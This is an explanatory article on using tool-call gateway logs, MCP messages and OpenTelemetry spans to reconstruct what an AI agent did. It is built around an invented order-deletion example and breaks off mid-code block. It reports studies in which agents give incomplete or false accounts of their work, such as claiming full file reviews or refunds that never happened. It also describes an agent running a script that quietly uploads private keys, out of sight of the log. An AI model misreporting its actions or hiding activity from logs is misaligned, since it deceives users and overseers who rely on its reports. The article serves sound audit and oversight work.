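# Tool-call gateway logs as evidence of what an AI agent did

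## What are the three records of an agent's work?

A tool-call log is a record of the requests an AI agent sends to other software and the answers that come back. People use it to find out afterwards what the agent did. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe argues that most companies assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorized it after an incident, until they have to try.

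*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues goals on its own, uses tools such as web browsers or code executors, and runs in a loop, making one decision after another. It uses "log" for anything a system records along the way, including prompts, the model's reasoning and test scores. A tool-call log is narrower and contains only the tool calls and their responses.

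The three records of an agent's work are the gateway log, the self-report (the agent's own message about what it did), and the system state (the current condition of the files, databases and accounts it worked on). Ideally all three agree, but they come from different sources and go wrong in different ways.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text, so it needs a program around it, called a harness or scaffold, to delete a file or query a database. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies the arguments the tool accepts. To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Software runs the matching code and adds the tool response to the conversation, and the harness queries the model again with the updated conversation. This repeats until the model produces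 an ordinary message instead of another tool call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, its guide for developers who build on Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer's application usually runs the code, but Anthropic runs it on its own servers for a few tools, such as web search. When an application runs its own tool, the model receives the tool's schema before the call and the result afterwards, but never the code.

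Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A single turn, from the user's request to the agent's reply, can contain hundreds of tool calls. Bolin notes that the agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, but every turn also ends with a message, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The basic loop doesn't check this message against the files on disk. It ends when the model stops making tool calls, whether or not the file exists.

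### The Model Context Protocol

Duraphe writes that before there was a common standard, each AI vendor built its own incompatible connections between agents and a company's systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, replaced many of these connections. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers began it in the summer of 2024, and Anthropic published it that November. In December 2025 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation.

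MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a coding tool. It holds the conversation and communicates with the model. For each server, the host creates a client that communicates only with that server. The server is a separate program, on the same machine or across the internet, that offers tools and runs them. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation. A server that deletes records therefore receives the arguments of the call, but does not necessarily receive the message in which a person asked for the deletion.

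The two most important messages here are `tools/list`, which a client sends to get a server's list of tools, and `tools/call`, which it sends to have the server run one. The response contains text or other content, sometimes a structured value, and a flag named `isError`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that defines these messages, describes the structured value as "server-produced result data", and the server also sets the flag. Model Context Protocol's *Errors* explains that a developer who wants the model to see a failure writes the tool so that it returns `isError: true`. Whoever writes the tool therefore largely decides what counts as a failure.

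The protocol carries a great deal of traffic. When its maintainers released the current version on July 28, 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software libraries at close to half a billion a month. Four months later, *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reported more than 700 million downloads in 30 days for a slightly different set of libraries, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads are a loose measure of use, since one automated build can fetch the same library many times a day. Counts of tool calls measure use more directly. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, and that one company, Resend, passed a million calls in a single month. Nobody watches calls at that volume, so anyone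 who wants to know what happened in one of them depends on what a program recorded.

### One task and its records

Here is an invented example; the shop, the tool and the numbers are all made up. An online shop's order database contains test orders, which developers created to try out the checkout page. An employee tells an agent to remove the test orders from before April. The agent calls a tool named `delete_orders`. Without their identifiers and other metadata, the request and the response look like this in MCP:

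```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_orders",
            "arguments": {"status": "test", "before": "2026-04-01"}}}

{"result": {"structuredContent": {"ok": true, "deleted": 212},
            "isError": false}}
```

The agent then reports to the employee: "I removed the test orders."

| Record | Author | When | What it holds in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The language model | After the last tool response | "I removed the test orders." |
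| Tool-call log | The harness, or other software between the agent and the tool | As the call goes out and as the response comes back | `delete_orders` with `{"status":"test","before":"2026-04-01"}`; response `{"ok":true,"deleted":212}` |
| System state | The database, as it carries out commands from the tool and from every other program with access | At each change | The orders now in the database |

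The last cell is vague on purpose. Neither the request, nor the response, nor the agent's sentence is a look at the orders themselves.

**The self-report** comes last, and the model writes it from the conversation so far. Bolin explains that when the conversation grows past a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands in for the earlier events. The self-report on a long task may therefore be based partly on a summary.

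The most common fault in agents' reports, if it is a fault, is leaving things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared final messages with logged actions in thousands of real coding sessions and found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Much of the omission is due to brevity, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. The invented report is similarly brief and omits the word "April", so a reader who had not seen the request could think that every test order is gone.

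Reports can also be false. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, all small enough for the model to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, the final response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files. A file counted as opened if even one line found only in that file appeared anywhere in the tool output.

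Smyth and colleagues checked what agents claimed against what their tool calls had returned. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) applied a harder test by checking claims against the state of the system. In one case, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database has no record of it. Advani calls this false success. It made up 45% of the failed tasks in a simulated airline and 47% in a simulated shop. In a different benchmark, of everyday tasks in personal apps, agents filed an explicit verdict on their own work in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those the verdict was "success". These figures are shares of failures, not of all tasks, and most of the airline and shop tasks succeeded. The app benchmark used models that are now quite old, but the much more recent models that Smyth and colleagues tested also made false claims.

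**The tool-call log** grows as the agent works. A typical entry has two parts. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, found one event for the call, with the tool's name, an identifier and the arguments, and a later event for the response, with the same identifier, the output, an error flag and a timestamp. An investigator can match each call to its response and put them in order without reading the agent's prose.

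Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat a log of tool calls as independent of the agent, because the scaffold writes it as calls happen and the agent does not compose it. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) describe the trajectory, the harness's running record of a session, as something the agent reports about itself, and as evidence only to the extent that the agent cooperates. The disagreement is partly about what "agent" means. Other software does write the log if the agent is just the language model. But if the agent is the whole program, including the harness, then it writes its own log, often on a machine where it can also edit files. A gateway, which is a separate program that forwards calls between agents and tool servers, separates the log further from the model.

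Either way, the log can omit things that matter, because it records nothing smaller than a call. Bühler and colleagues describe an agent that runs a helper script, which reads the user's private keys and uploads them. The trajectory then contains only the one command, not the files the script read or the host it contacted. The log can also repeat a tool's errors, since it stores whatever response the tool sent. There may also be no log at all. The MCP specification only recommends, in one line of a list of security advice, that clients log tool usage for audit purposes, and Duraphe complains that the protocol has no built-in logging standard.

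**The system state** is what the database contains at a given moment. Because it is the data itself and not a description of it, it can't misstate what the database holds. But it doesn't show how the data got that way or who changed it. An orders table with no test orders from March looks the same whether the agent deleted them, a nightly clean-up job did, or no developer ever created any. Other programs also keep writing to the table after the agent has finished, so its contents on Friday are weak evidence of what happened on Tuesday. To find the effect of a call, someone has to know what the table held before the call and rule out everyone else who could have changed it.

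### Why the log is a middle layer

The log stands between the report and the state, and the order of events in the example shows why. The model emits its request, and the logging software copies it before the call has changed anything. The request reaches the server, where the tool's code runs and sends a command to the database. Only this step can change an order, and the logging software doesn't record it. The code then puts together a response, which the logging software copies before it goes on to the model. The model uses that response to write its sentence to the employee.

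The log has an advantage over the self-report because the model cannot leave out an entry, round it off, or make it sound more hopeful. If the agent had never called `delete_orders`, a complete log would have no entry for that call, even if the final message confidently reported the deletion. But the logging software writes the first half of each entry before the change and the second half from the tool's response, without checking the orders themselves.

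Most of the words in an entry come from the model and the tool, not the logging software. The model chose the arguments, turning the employee's "before April" into a cutoff of April 1, 2026. The tool's code chose the response. The number 212 might be the database's own count of the rows it deleted, or the tool might have counted the matching orders before issuing the command. The log entry would be the same either way. It is evidence only that this request went out, that this response came back, and roughly when.

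The self-report is based on that same response. The model never saw the tool's code or the orders table. When it wrote "I removed the test orders", its only evidence was `{"ok":true,"deleted":212}`, which is also what a reader of the log has. If the response is wrong, the log and the report will both be wrong, and they will still match when someone compares them.

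## What does a tool-call gateway see and write down?

An MCP client sends its calls to a gateway as if the gateway were the server. The gateway can log anything in the messages it forwards and add its own data, such as the time and whether it let the call through.

### One call, there and back

Suppose the shop's order server runs on another machine. The client then reaches it over HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. An HTTP request has a body, which holds the content, and headers, which are short labelled lines in front of the body. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the client to send each message as an HTTP request of its own. The body follows JSON-RPC, a convention in which every request has an `id`, a method and parameters, and the response repeats the `id`. With a placeholder for the credential, the invented deletion looks like this:

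```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer <credential>
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: delete_orders

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "delete_orders",
   "arguments": {"status": "test", "before": "2026-04-01"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
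     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
       {"name": "shop-assistant", "version": "1.0"},
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

When this request arrives, the gateway can record the time, the tool and the arguments as received. Identifying the caller is harder, because the `clientInfo` field is only a name that the client gives itself. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify this field and that nobody should rely on it for security decisions. The credential in the `Authorization` header is better evidence because the gateway can check it, but it identifies its holder, which may be a whole service rather than the employee who asked for the deletion.

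The gateway then decides whether to allow the call. If it refuses, the server never receives the request and so can't log it. In *Governance as Infrastructure*, Nwodo and Garg (2026) therefore want the gateway to keep its own record of every decision and the rule behind it. Records of denials are worth keeping because they are often the only trace of something an agent tried and failed to do.

If the gateway allows a call, it forwards the call to the right server, sometimes under a different tool name. Tool names only have to be unique within one server, so the Model Context Protocol recommends that a program combining several servers add something to tell them apart, for example a server prefix. Anyone comparing the two logs therefore needs to know that the same call might appear as `orders_delete_orders` in the gateway's log and `delete_orders` in the server's.

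The response comes back by the same route:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text",
                "text": "{\"ok\": true, \"deleted\": 212}"}],
   "structuredContent": {"ok": true, "deleted": 212},
   "isError": false}}
```

The gateway can copy this and record how long it took. The duration includes the trip to the server and back, and it doesn't show when the database did its part of the work.

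A gateway can easily misrecord whether a call succeeded. If the agent asks for a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a JSON-RPC `error` in place of a `result`, but if the tool exists and rejects an argument, such as a date, the server returns an ordinary `result` with `isError` set to true. In the Model Context Protocol's example of a rejected date, `resultType` is still `complete`. A gateway that only looks for `error` objects, or that takes `complete` to mean success, will log the rejected call as a success.

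### Four places to log the call

Other programs along the route can log the same call. *Proxy Modes for Agent-Tool Protocols* (Gaikwad, 2026) classifies the programs that people insert between clients and servers. It is an individual's draft, formatted like an internet standard but not itself a standard. In its survey of twelve such programs, no two were interchangeable without reconfiguring a client or a server. The survey covered only public, documented programs, but it is a good reason not to assume much about a log just because the program that wrote it is called a "gateway".

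The first place to record a tool call is a hook in the agent's own software, which is code that the harness runs around each call. A hook captures the most context, because it can store the employee's instruction next to the call. It can also record calls to tools that don't use MCP, such as a coding agent's shell, and calls that the harness blocked before sending. Microsoft documents an interceptor of roughly this kind, which filters tool calls, can hold one for a person's approval, and logs every call. The weakness of a hook is that it runs inside the program it is supposed to watch. It also covers only that program, so a company with five kinds of agent needs five hooks.

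Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine. The client starts the server as a process and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio). Gaikwad notes that this leaves no network path to intercept. The messages can instead be logged by a wrapper, a small program that the client starts in place of the server. The wrapper starts the real server and logs the messages it passes in both directions. This works for any client that starts the server through the wrapper, including clients with no hooks of their own.

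However, a wrapper has little information about the caller's identity. Stdio messages have no HTTP headers, and under the Model Context Protocol, programs that use stdio should take credentials from their environment instead of using the protocol's authorization scheme. The wrapper may be able to identify only the account that started the process. It also can't treat one process as one conversation, because a client may send unrelated requests through the same connection.

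A network gateway records calls from many agents to many servers in one place and one format, along with its decisions to allow or deny them. The log can be kept on a machine that the agents cannot write to. But the gateway has no access to the conversation or the server's internal work, and it does not record calls that bypass it.

Code inside the server runs closest to the change, so it can record which function ran, what command that function sent to the database, and what exception came back. A gateway receives only what the tool's developer chose to return, which might be "Something went wrong" even when the server's code had a precise database error. The server's log also includes calls from clients that never used the gateway. But that log covers only one server and omits calls that the gateway denied. The same developer often writes both the tool and its logging, so one mistaken assumption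 can affect both.

The hook would have the best evidence of why the agent made the deletion call. The gateway would be the place to check which other agents called `delete_orders` that week, and only the server could show the command the database received.

### What products store

Most products record less than they could. Boomi's *MCP Gateway audit logs* documents an event named `tool_used`. In that format, the shop's deletion would look something like this:

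```json
{"timestamp": "2026-09-15T09:14:03.120Z",
 "createdAt": "2026-09-15T09:14:05.480Z",
 "eventType": "tool_used",
 "payload": {"toolName": "delete_orders",
             "targetServerName": "orders",
             "args": {"status": "test", "before": "2026-04-01"},
             "consumerTag": "shop-assistant"}}
```

Each entry includes all the arguments, but the documented fields don't include a response, error or duration. The two timestamps don't give a duration either, because the second is when the gateway saved the entry to disk.

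Zscaler's *Tool-Call Audit Logging* covers code inside the security company's own MCP server, and its log has a different gap. Each call produces two lines. For the deletion they might be:

```text
[TOOL CALL] delete_orders | args: {status: "test", before: "2026-04-01"}
[TOOL OK] delete_orders | 180ms | ok
```

Zscaler never logs the full response, on the grounds that audit logs shouldn't be data dumps. It logs a summary instead, such as "15 items" for a list, or the exception's type and message if the call failed. The summary might well omit the count of 212. The documented log lines also have no call identifier, so if two agents call the same tool at once, a reader may not be able to tell which outcome belongs to which request.

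Aptible, a hosting company with its own gateway, lists each call with its number of arguments. It stores the argument values encrypted, and a reader has to expand a row to see them. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* adds a risk tier and labels every call as successful, failed or blocked.

| Product | Caller | Arguments | Response or outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boomi | Optional tag, such as "Claude" | Full | None listed | None listed |
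| Aptible | Name of the client program | Count, with encrypted values behind it | None listed | None listed |
| Zscaler | None listed | Values, with likely secrets masked | Short summary, or the exception | Milliseconds |
| Cloudflare | User and client | Omits values it considers secret | Successful, failed or blocked | Yes |

The missing responses matter most. The Boomi entry above would look the same if the database had been offline and the tool had returned an error. If an agent called `delete_orders`, got an error and reported success, a reader could not detect the false report from that log.

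Arguments and responses can contain customers' personal data, which is a good reason to store less. Zscaler masks any argument whose name contains "password", "secret", "token", "key" or "credential", and accepts that this will sometimes hide harmless values. The masking checks only names, so a password in a field called `notes` would go into the log in plain text.

Default settings also affect which records are available. Zscaler's logging is off until someone turns it on. Boomi's is on by default, but it deletes log files after 14 days unless the operator changes the setting, so an investigation that starts after that may find nothing. Boomi's log also records changes to each agent's permissions and to the list of approved tools, so it can show what an agent was able to call on a given day as well as what it did call.

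Nwodo and Garg propose a minimum record that goes beyond the documented fields of all four products. It includes each party in the chain between the person and the tool, the rule behind each decision, the data the call touched, and an identifier linking the call to the rest of the task. Even this record would include only the status of the result, not the full response.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

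The current version of MCP changed several things that logs depended on. Gateways will have to handle traffic from older versions for some time, because developers who use the TypeScript library must explicitly choose the new version, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*.

**The new version has no sessions.** In the old version, a server could issue a session ID, which the client repeated in a header on later requests. This seemed like a natural way to group the calls in one task. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that a team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used session IDs to track which clients made which calls.

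Session IDs were never a very good way to tell which calls belonged together. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed them, reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one session from launch until they closed. So ten calls in one task could look like ten sessions, and a day of unrelated conversations could look like one. In an automated survey of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90% had no code of their own that referred to the session ID.

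Alexander suggests grouping calls by the owner of the credential, or by a correlation ID that travels with each request. Grouping by owner merges tasks that the same employee runs at the same time. A correlation ID works only if every program passes it along. The specification reserves a field for this ID as part of OpenTelemetry's trace context.

A gateway needs to give each log entry its own identifier because the JSON-RPC `id` can repeat. The Model Context Protocol requires a request's `id` to differ only from those of the sender's other requests that are still waiting for a response. The TypeScript and Python libraries count upwards separately for each client, so a busy gateway will receive many requests with `id` 7 in a day.

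**The tool's name is in a header.** The `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers repeat information from the body. Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, explains that a gateway previously had to parse the whole JSON body before it could apply a rule such as a limit on calls to one tool. Now it can match on a header. (It still has to decrypt the connection, since encryption covers the headers as well.)

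This reduces the computing a gateway needs, but it also makes it easy to build one whose log has no arguments. A gateway that reads only headers would record that someone called `delete_orders`, but not whether the call covered test orders from before April or every order in the shop. A server can ask clients to copy particular arguments into headers whose names begin with `Mcp-Param-`, but only if those arguments are text, whole numbers or true-or-false values. Model Context Protocol advises developers not to put passwords or personal data in these headers, because intermediaries can read them.

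A header could also be false, because the client writes both the header and the body. A faulty or malicious client could put `list_orders` in the header and `delete_orders` in the body. Under the new version, a server that reads the body must reject such a request with error code -32020. A gateway that logs only the request headers would still record a harmless `list_orders` call, so it should log the rejection as well. Older versions of the protocol have no such check, so Körbächer advises gateways to confirm the protocol version before trusting the headers, and to reject older requests or read their bodies.

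**State has moved into the arguments.** Without sessions, a server that needs to remember something between calls returns a handle, an identifier that the model includes in later calls. In Alexander's example, `create_basket` returns `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model passes that string to `add_item` and `checkout`. This makes related calls easier to trace in a log, because a search for `bsk_a1b2c3` finds every logged call that used the basket. Previously, the connection between those calls may have existed only inside the server.

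Handles don't identify an agent, though. Alexander describes several agents adding products to one shared basket, each using its own browser, so calls that share a handle can come from many agents. Handles also make individual entries less informative. The `checkout` call contains only the basket's identifier, so to learn what the agent bought, a reader has to find the earlier `add_item` calls. That is impossible if the gateway didn't store arguments, and it may fail if the log masks them. Zscaler's rule, for example, would mask a handle named `basket_key`.

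**One action can take two calls.** Sometimes a tool needs more information before it can finish. The shop's server might want the employee to confirm the deletion. Under the old version, it could send the client a question of its own while the original call stayed open. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) replaces this with a retry:

1. The client calls `delete_orders` with `id` 7.
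2. The server returns a result whose `resultType` is `input_required`, along with its question. This ends the first request.
3. The client puts the question to the employee.
4. The client calls `delete_orders` again with the same arguments, the employee's answer and a new `id`, such as 8.
5. The server deletes the orders and returns a `complete` result.

Simply counting the calls in this log gives two deletions, when there was only one. The server can include a string called `requestState` in its first response, which the client must then return unchanged. The gateway can't interpret the string, but it can link the two calls by matching the copies. The specification lets the server omit the string if the response contains a question. The reader then has to rely on the tool, the arguments, the labels on the question and answer, and the timing. A server may also ask more than once. If the client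 never retries, the log has a `delete_orders` call that deleted nothing.

The second request is also useful evidence of approval, since it contains the employee's answer. But it shows only that the client sent "accept", because the gateway has no record of anyone pressing a button.

Lost connections can produce a similar pair of entries. According to its list of changes, Model Context Protocol has removed the feature that let clients resume a broken response, so a client that loses the connection must now send the call again as a new request with a new `id`. The server should stop work on the first request as soon as practical, but by then the database may already have deleted the orders. Deleting the same test orders twice does no harm, but issuing the same refund twice would, and the log alone might not show whether the first refund went through.

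### Snap's gateway and the missing person

In a large deployment, the caller may be the hardest field to record correctly. Snap's *MCP Gateway* describes how the company connects its employees and their agents to internal tools. The gateway covers more than 60 MCP servers and 1,100 tools. In the week ending October 11, 2026, people and Casper, an agent that works on employees' behalf, made about 1.6 million calls through it. Automated programs make several million more a week under service accounts, which belong to software.

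Snap first gave employees a proxy that ran on their own machines, where most of the MCP servers also ran. This setup became hard to manage with more than about ten servers. The company then moved to a shared central gateway, partly for convenience and partly to see more of what agents were doing.

The move exposed a problem with identity. One of the first servers Snap tested worked on an engineer's machine, but the same call was rejected as forbidden when sent through a central gateway. The receiving service's log recorded the MCP server's service account as the caller, not the engineer. In another test, an agent opened a pull request (a proposed code change) for an engineer, and the agent's GitHub app appeared as the author.

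Snap's internal services normally check only the service that called them directly. If service A calls service B, and B calls C, then C receives B's identity but not A's. An agent adds another step to this chain. Even if every program correctly logs its immediate caller, the final log may not identify the person who started the chain.

Snap solves this with an Agent Attestation Token, a signed-in identity sent with the call. The token names both the original requester and the agent making the call. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token that names someone else as the requester, and they must first check who that person is. For a request from Slack, for example, Snap verifies Slack's signature on the message and looks up the sender before it issues the token.

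The gateway reads the token, attributes the call to the original requester, and passes the token on. For a restricted tool, it denies the call unless both the person and the agent have permission. It records calls, authorizations and denials. Snap's own MCP servers forward the token to the internal services behind them, so those services can identify the person as well.

Outside services need a different method, so a separate system at Snap holds employees' credentials and calls the outside service as the employee. This identifies the right person, but the service may have no sign that an agent was involved. Cloudflare addresses this by visibly labeling changes in the destination application as made by an agent session acting for a particular person. Without a similar label, an investigator who finds an unexpected edit under an employee's name would have to check the gateway's log to learn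 whether the employee or an agent made it.

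## What do the OpenTelemetry conventions put in a tool-call record?

Boomi, Aptible, Zscaler and Cloudflare each log tool calls in their own format, so a company that uses several of these products has to learn several formats before it can search for one deletion. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, offers a common format for programs to record what they are doing and a standard way to send those records to other software. Engineers mostly use it to find out why a service is slow or failing. An engineer investigating a slow tool needs the call's duration much more than its arguments, which explains much of what OpenTelemetry's tool-call records leave out.

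### Instrumentation, spans and conventions

OpenTelemetry (2026) describes instrumentation as code that observes what happens inside an application and turns it into telemetry, or data about how the application runs. Semantic conventions give the people who write that code a shared vocabulary. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions* defines them as keys and values for common concepts, protocols and operations. For example, `error.type` is the key for the kind of error that ended an operation. If two developers use this key when they instrument libraries in different languages, one search for `error.type` will find the errors from both.

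OpenTelemetry records a tool call as a span, which describes one timed operation and has a name, a start, an end and a list of key-value pairs called attributes. Google Cloud defines a trace as a single end-to-end operation composed of spans. If the trace covers everything the shop's agent did after the employee asked it to remove the old test orders, then the model's first response, the `delete_orders` call and the model's final message each have a span.

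Someone has to install or write instrumentation in the harness, the gateway or the server, because the conventions don't record anything by themselves. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI models and agents, points out that the conventions don't automatically instrument every layer.

The conventions for generative AI are also unfinished. Holloran's *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026) reported on December 4, 2026 that everything in them still had the status "Development", so attribute names can change. In 2026 OpenTelemetry moved them and its MCP conventions to a separate repository, leaving a notice, *Moved*, at the old address. According to TrueFoundry, the new repository had no official release as of August 21. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) found no public timeline for a stable version, but thought the core concepts had settled enough to make building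 on them a reasonable bet.

Changes between versions of the conventions can confuse someone reading an old log. OpenTelemetry tells developers whose instrumentation follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format unless an operator opts in to the new one. According to Greptime's history, the details of tool calls and the MCP conventions were added in later releases. So an older library may have no standard place for a call's arguments, and one company's log may contain two sets of names for the same thing.

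### The `execute_tool` span

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span named `execute_tool` for running a tool and gives each attribute a requirement level. Instrumentation must include Required attributes, and must include Conditionally Required ones when their conditions hold. It should include Recommended attributes but can leave them out. It includes Opt-In attributes only if someone turns them on.

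In the April 2026 text, the span has eight attributes:

| Attribute | Requirement level | Value for the shop's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `execute_tool` |
| `error.type` | Conditionally Required, if the operation ended in an error | Absent |
| `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended | `delete_orders` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended, if available | `call_8Hq2` |
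| `gen_ai.tool.description` | Recommended, if available | "Delete orders that match a filter" |
| `gen_ai.tool.type` | Recommended, if available | `function` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-In | `{"status":"test","before":"2026-04-01"}` |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-In | `{"ok":true,"deleted":212}` |

The convention always requires only one attribute, the operation's name. A span for a successful call could therefore comply while recording only `execute_tool` as an attribute, which shows that some tool ran. In practice, the tool's name will usually be there, since OpenTelemetry also recommends putting it in the span's name.

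The call ID lets a reader match the span to the model's request. The description is the developer's account of what the tool is for, so it isn't evidence of what the tool did. The type can be `function`, `extension` or `datastore`, depending roughly on where the tool runs and whether it looks up data. It doesn't reliably separate tools that read from tools that write, since a function that lists orders has the same type as one that deletes them.

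None of the eight attributes identifies the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* puts the agent's name and ID on a different span, `invoke_agent`, which covers the agent's whole run. A reader who starts from the tool's span has to follow the trace up to `invoke_agent` to learn which agent made the call.

### The same deletion with and without content

Here is the shop's deletion as a span with default settings. The identifiers are invented, and the layout is a simplified version of what a program would store:

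```json
{"name": "execute_tool delete_orders",
 "traceId": "7c1e5a90b3d24f6e8a1b2c3d4e5f6071",
 "spanId": "5d0c9e3b7a1f2468",
 "kind": "INTERNAL",
 "start": "2026-09-15T09:14:03.120Z",
 "end": "2026-09-15T09:14:03.300Z",
 "attributes": {
   "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
   "gen_ai.tool.name": "delete_orders",
   "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_8Hq2",
   "gen_ai.tool.description": "Delete orders that match a filter",
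   "gen_ai.tool.type": "function"}}
```

And here it is with content capture on:

```json
{"name": "execute_tool delete_orders",
 "traceId": "7c1e5a90b3d24f6e8a1b2c3d4e5f6071",
 "spanId": "5d0c9e3b7a1f2468",
 "kind": "INTERNAL",
 "start": "2026-09-15T09:14:03.120Z",
 "end": "2026-09-15T09:14:03.300Z",
 "attributes": {
   "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
   "gen_ai.tool.name": "delete_orders",
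   "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_8Hq2",
   "gen_ai.tool.description": "Delete orders that match a filter",
   "gen_ai.tool.type": "function",
   "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments":
     {"status": "test", "before": "2026-04-01"},
   "gen_ai.tool.call.result": {"ok": true, "deleted": 212}}}
```

The first span shows that `delete_orders` ran for 180 milliseconds without a recorded error, which is enough to find a slow tool. It doesn't show which orders the agent asked the tool to delete, so a request to delete every order in the shop would look the same.

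OpenTelemetry gives good reasons for the default: storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and to users' data. Holloran adds that a company's tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database. But a company that installs OpenTelemetry to watch performance, and later wants to investigate a deletion, may find that nobody stored the arguments.

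Even with content capture turned on, a tool-call record may lack the call's arguments and result. Holloran describes a setting that defaults to `NO_CONTENT`, which an operator can change to send content to spans, to events (separate records with their own timestamps), or to both. But OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows a weather query with capture off and then on, and the `execute_tool` span is identical in both versions, with no arguments and no result.

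With capture on, that content appears in the spans for the model calls. The first span contains the model's output, including its request for the weather in Paris. The second contains the model's next input, including the tool's response, "rainy, 57°F". An investigator who finds an empty `execute_tool` span should therefore check the model calls on either side of it. An operator who needs the arguments should make a test call and check what the instrumentation stored.

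For production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the messages elsewhere and putting a reference to them on the span. This allows stricter access rules for the messages. The April text has no common format for the references, only a note to document one later. To see all the evidence in such a system, a reader needs permission to access both the spans and the stored messages.

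### Client and server spans in MCP

The `execute_tool` span covers any tool, including one that the harness runs in its own code. OpenTelemetry has a separate convention for calls that go through MCP, with two more kinds of span. The client records one for sending the request, and the server records the other for handling it. Both have names such as `tools/call delete_orders`.

The tool's name goes in `gen_ai.tool.name`, as it does on `execute_tool`. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, warns developers against using `mcp.tool.name`, which the convention does not define. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists four attributes specific to the protocol: the method, the protocol version, the session ID and the address of a resource. Calls under the July 2026 version of MCP will have no session ID because that version has no sessions.

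The MCP client's span and the `execute_tool` span describe almost the same thing. If the MCP instrumentation can reliably detect that the harness is already recording an `execute_tool` span, it should add its attributes to that span instead of creating another. If it can't, the trace will contain two spans on the agent's side for one deletion. The server's span makes a third, and it is always separate because a different program produces it. Anyone counting tool calls has to allow for these extra spans.

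### Failed calls

OpenTelemetry's MCP convention covers the tool errors that are easy to log as successes. When a tool's result has `isError: true`, the instrumentation should set `error.type` to `tool_error`. If the server returns a JSON-RPC error instead, `error.type` should contain that error's code.

The `execute_tool` definition requires `error.type` if the operation ended in an error, but it doesn't mention `isError`. A harness that treats every returned result as a success could leave out `error.type`, and a chart of failed calls would then miss failures reported through `isError`.

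Even a correctly marked failure has little detail. The record contains the same value, `tool_error`, whether the order server rejected the date before touching the database or lost its connection halfway through the deletion. The result field can't distinguish the two cases either, because OpenTelemetry defines `gen_ai.tool.call.result` as what the call returned "if any and if execution was successful".

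Suppose `delete_orders` removes 150 orders, loses its connection, and returns the error "Connection lost after 150 deletions". Instrumentation that follows the definition will record the error type but no result, even with content capture on. The error text might still appear in the span for the next model call, because the harness passes it to the model. If the instrumentation doesn't capture the model's input, the trace will show a failed deletion with no sign that 150 orders were deleted.

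The error text is also hard for software to use. Developers who use Model Context Protocol's C# library can report a tool's failure by throwing an exception, whose message can say anything and becomes part of the error result. Vaughan (2026), in *The MCP Failure Gap*, describes a proposal to add structured fields to such errors, including one named `sideEffects`, which has the value `none` in the example. A prototype that used only the structured fields chose the right way to recover in all 21 test scenarios.

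A `sideEffects` field would help anyone reading a log of failures, though the tool would still be reporting on its own actions. In the lost-connection example, the tool might have no record of how many deletions the database had completed. The 21 scenarios tested whether software could act on the fields, not whether tools would fill them in correctly.

### How trace context joins the records

The client and the server each produce their own spans. To join them, the client sends identifiers along with the call, and these are the trace context. In MCP they travel in `_meta`, the part of a request that holds information about the request itself. With the other `_meta` fields left out, the deletion looks like this:

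```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "delete_orders",
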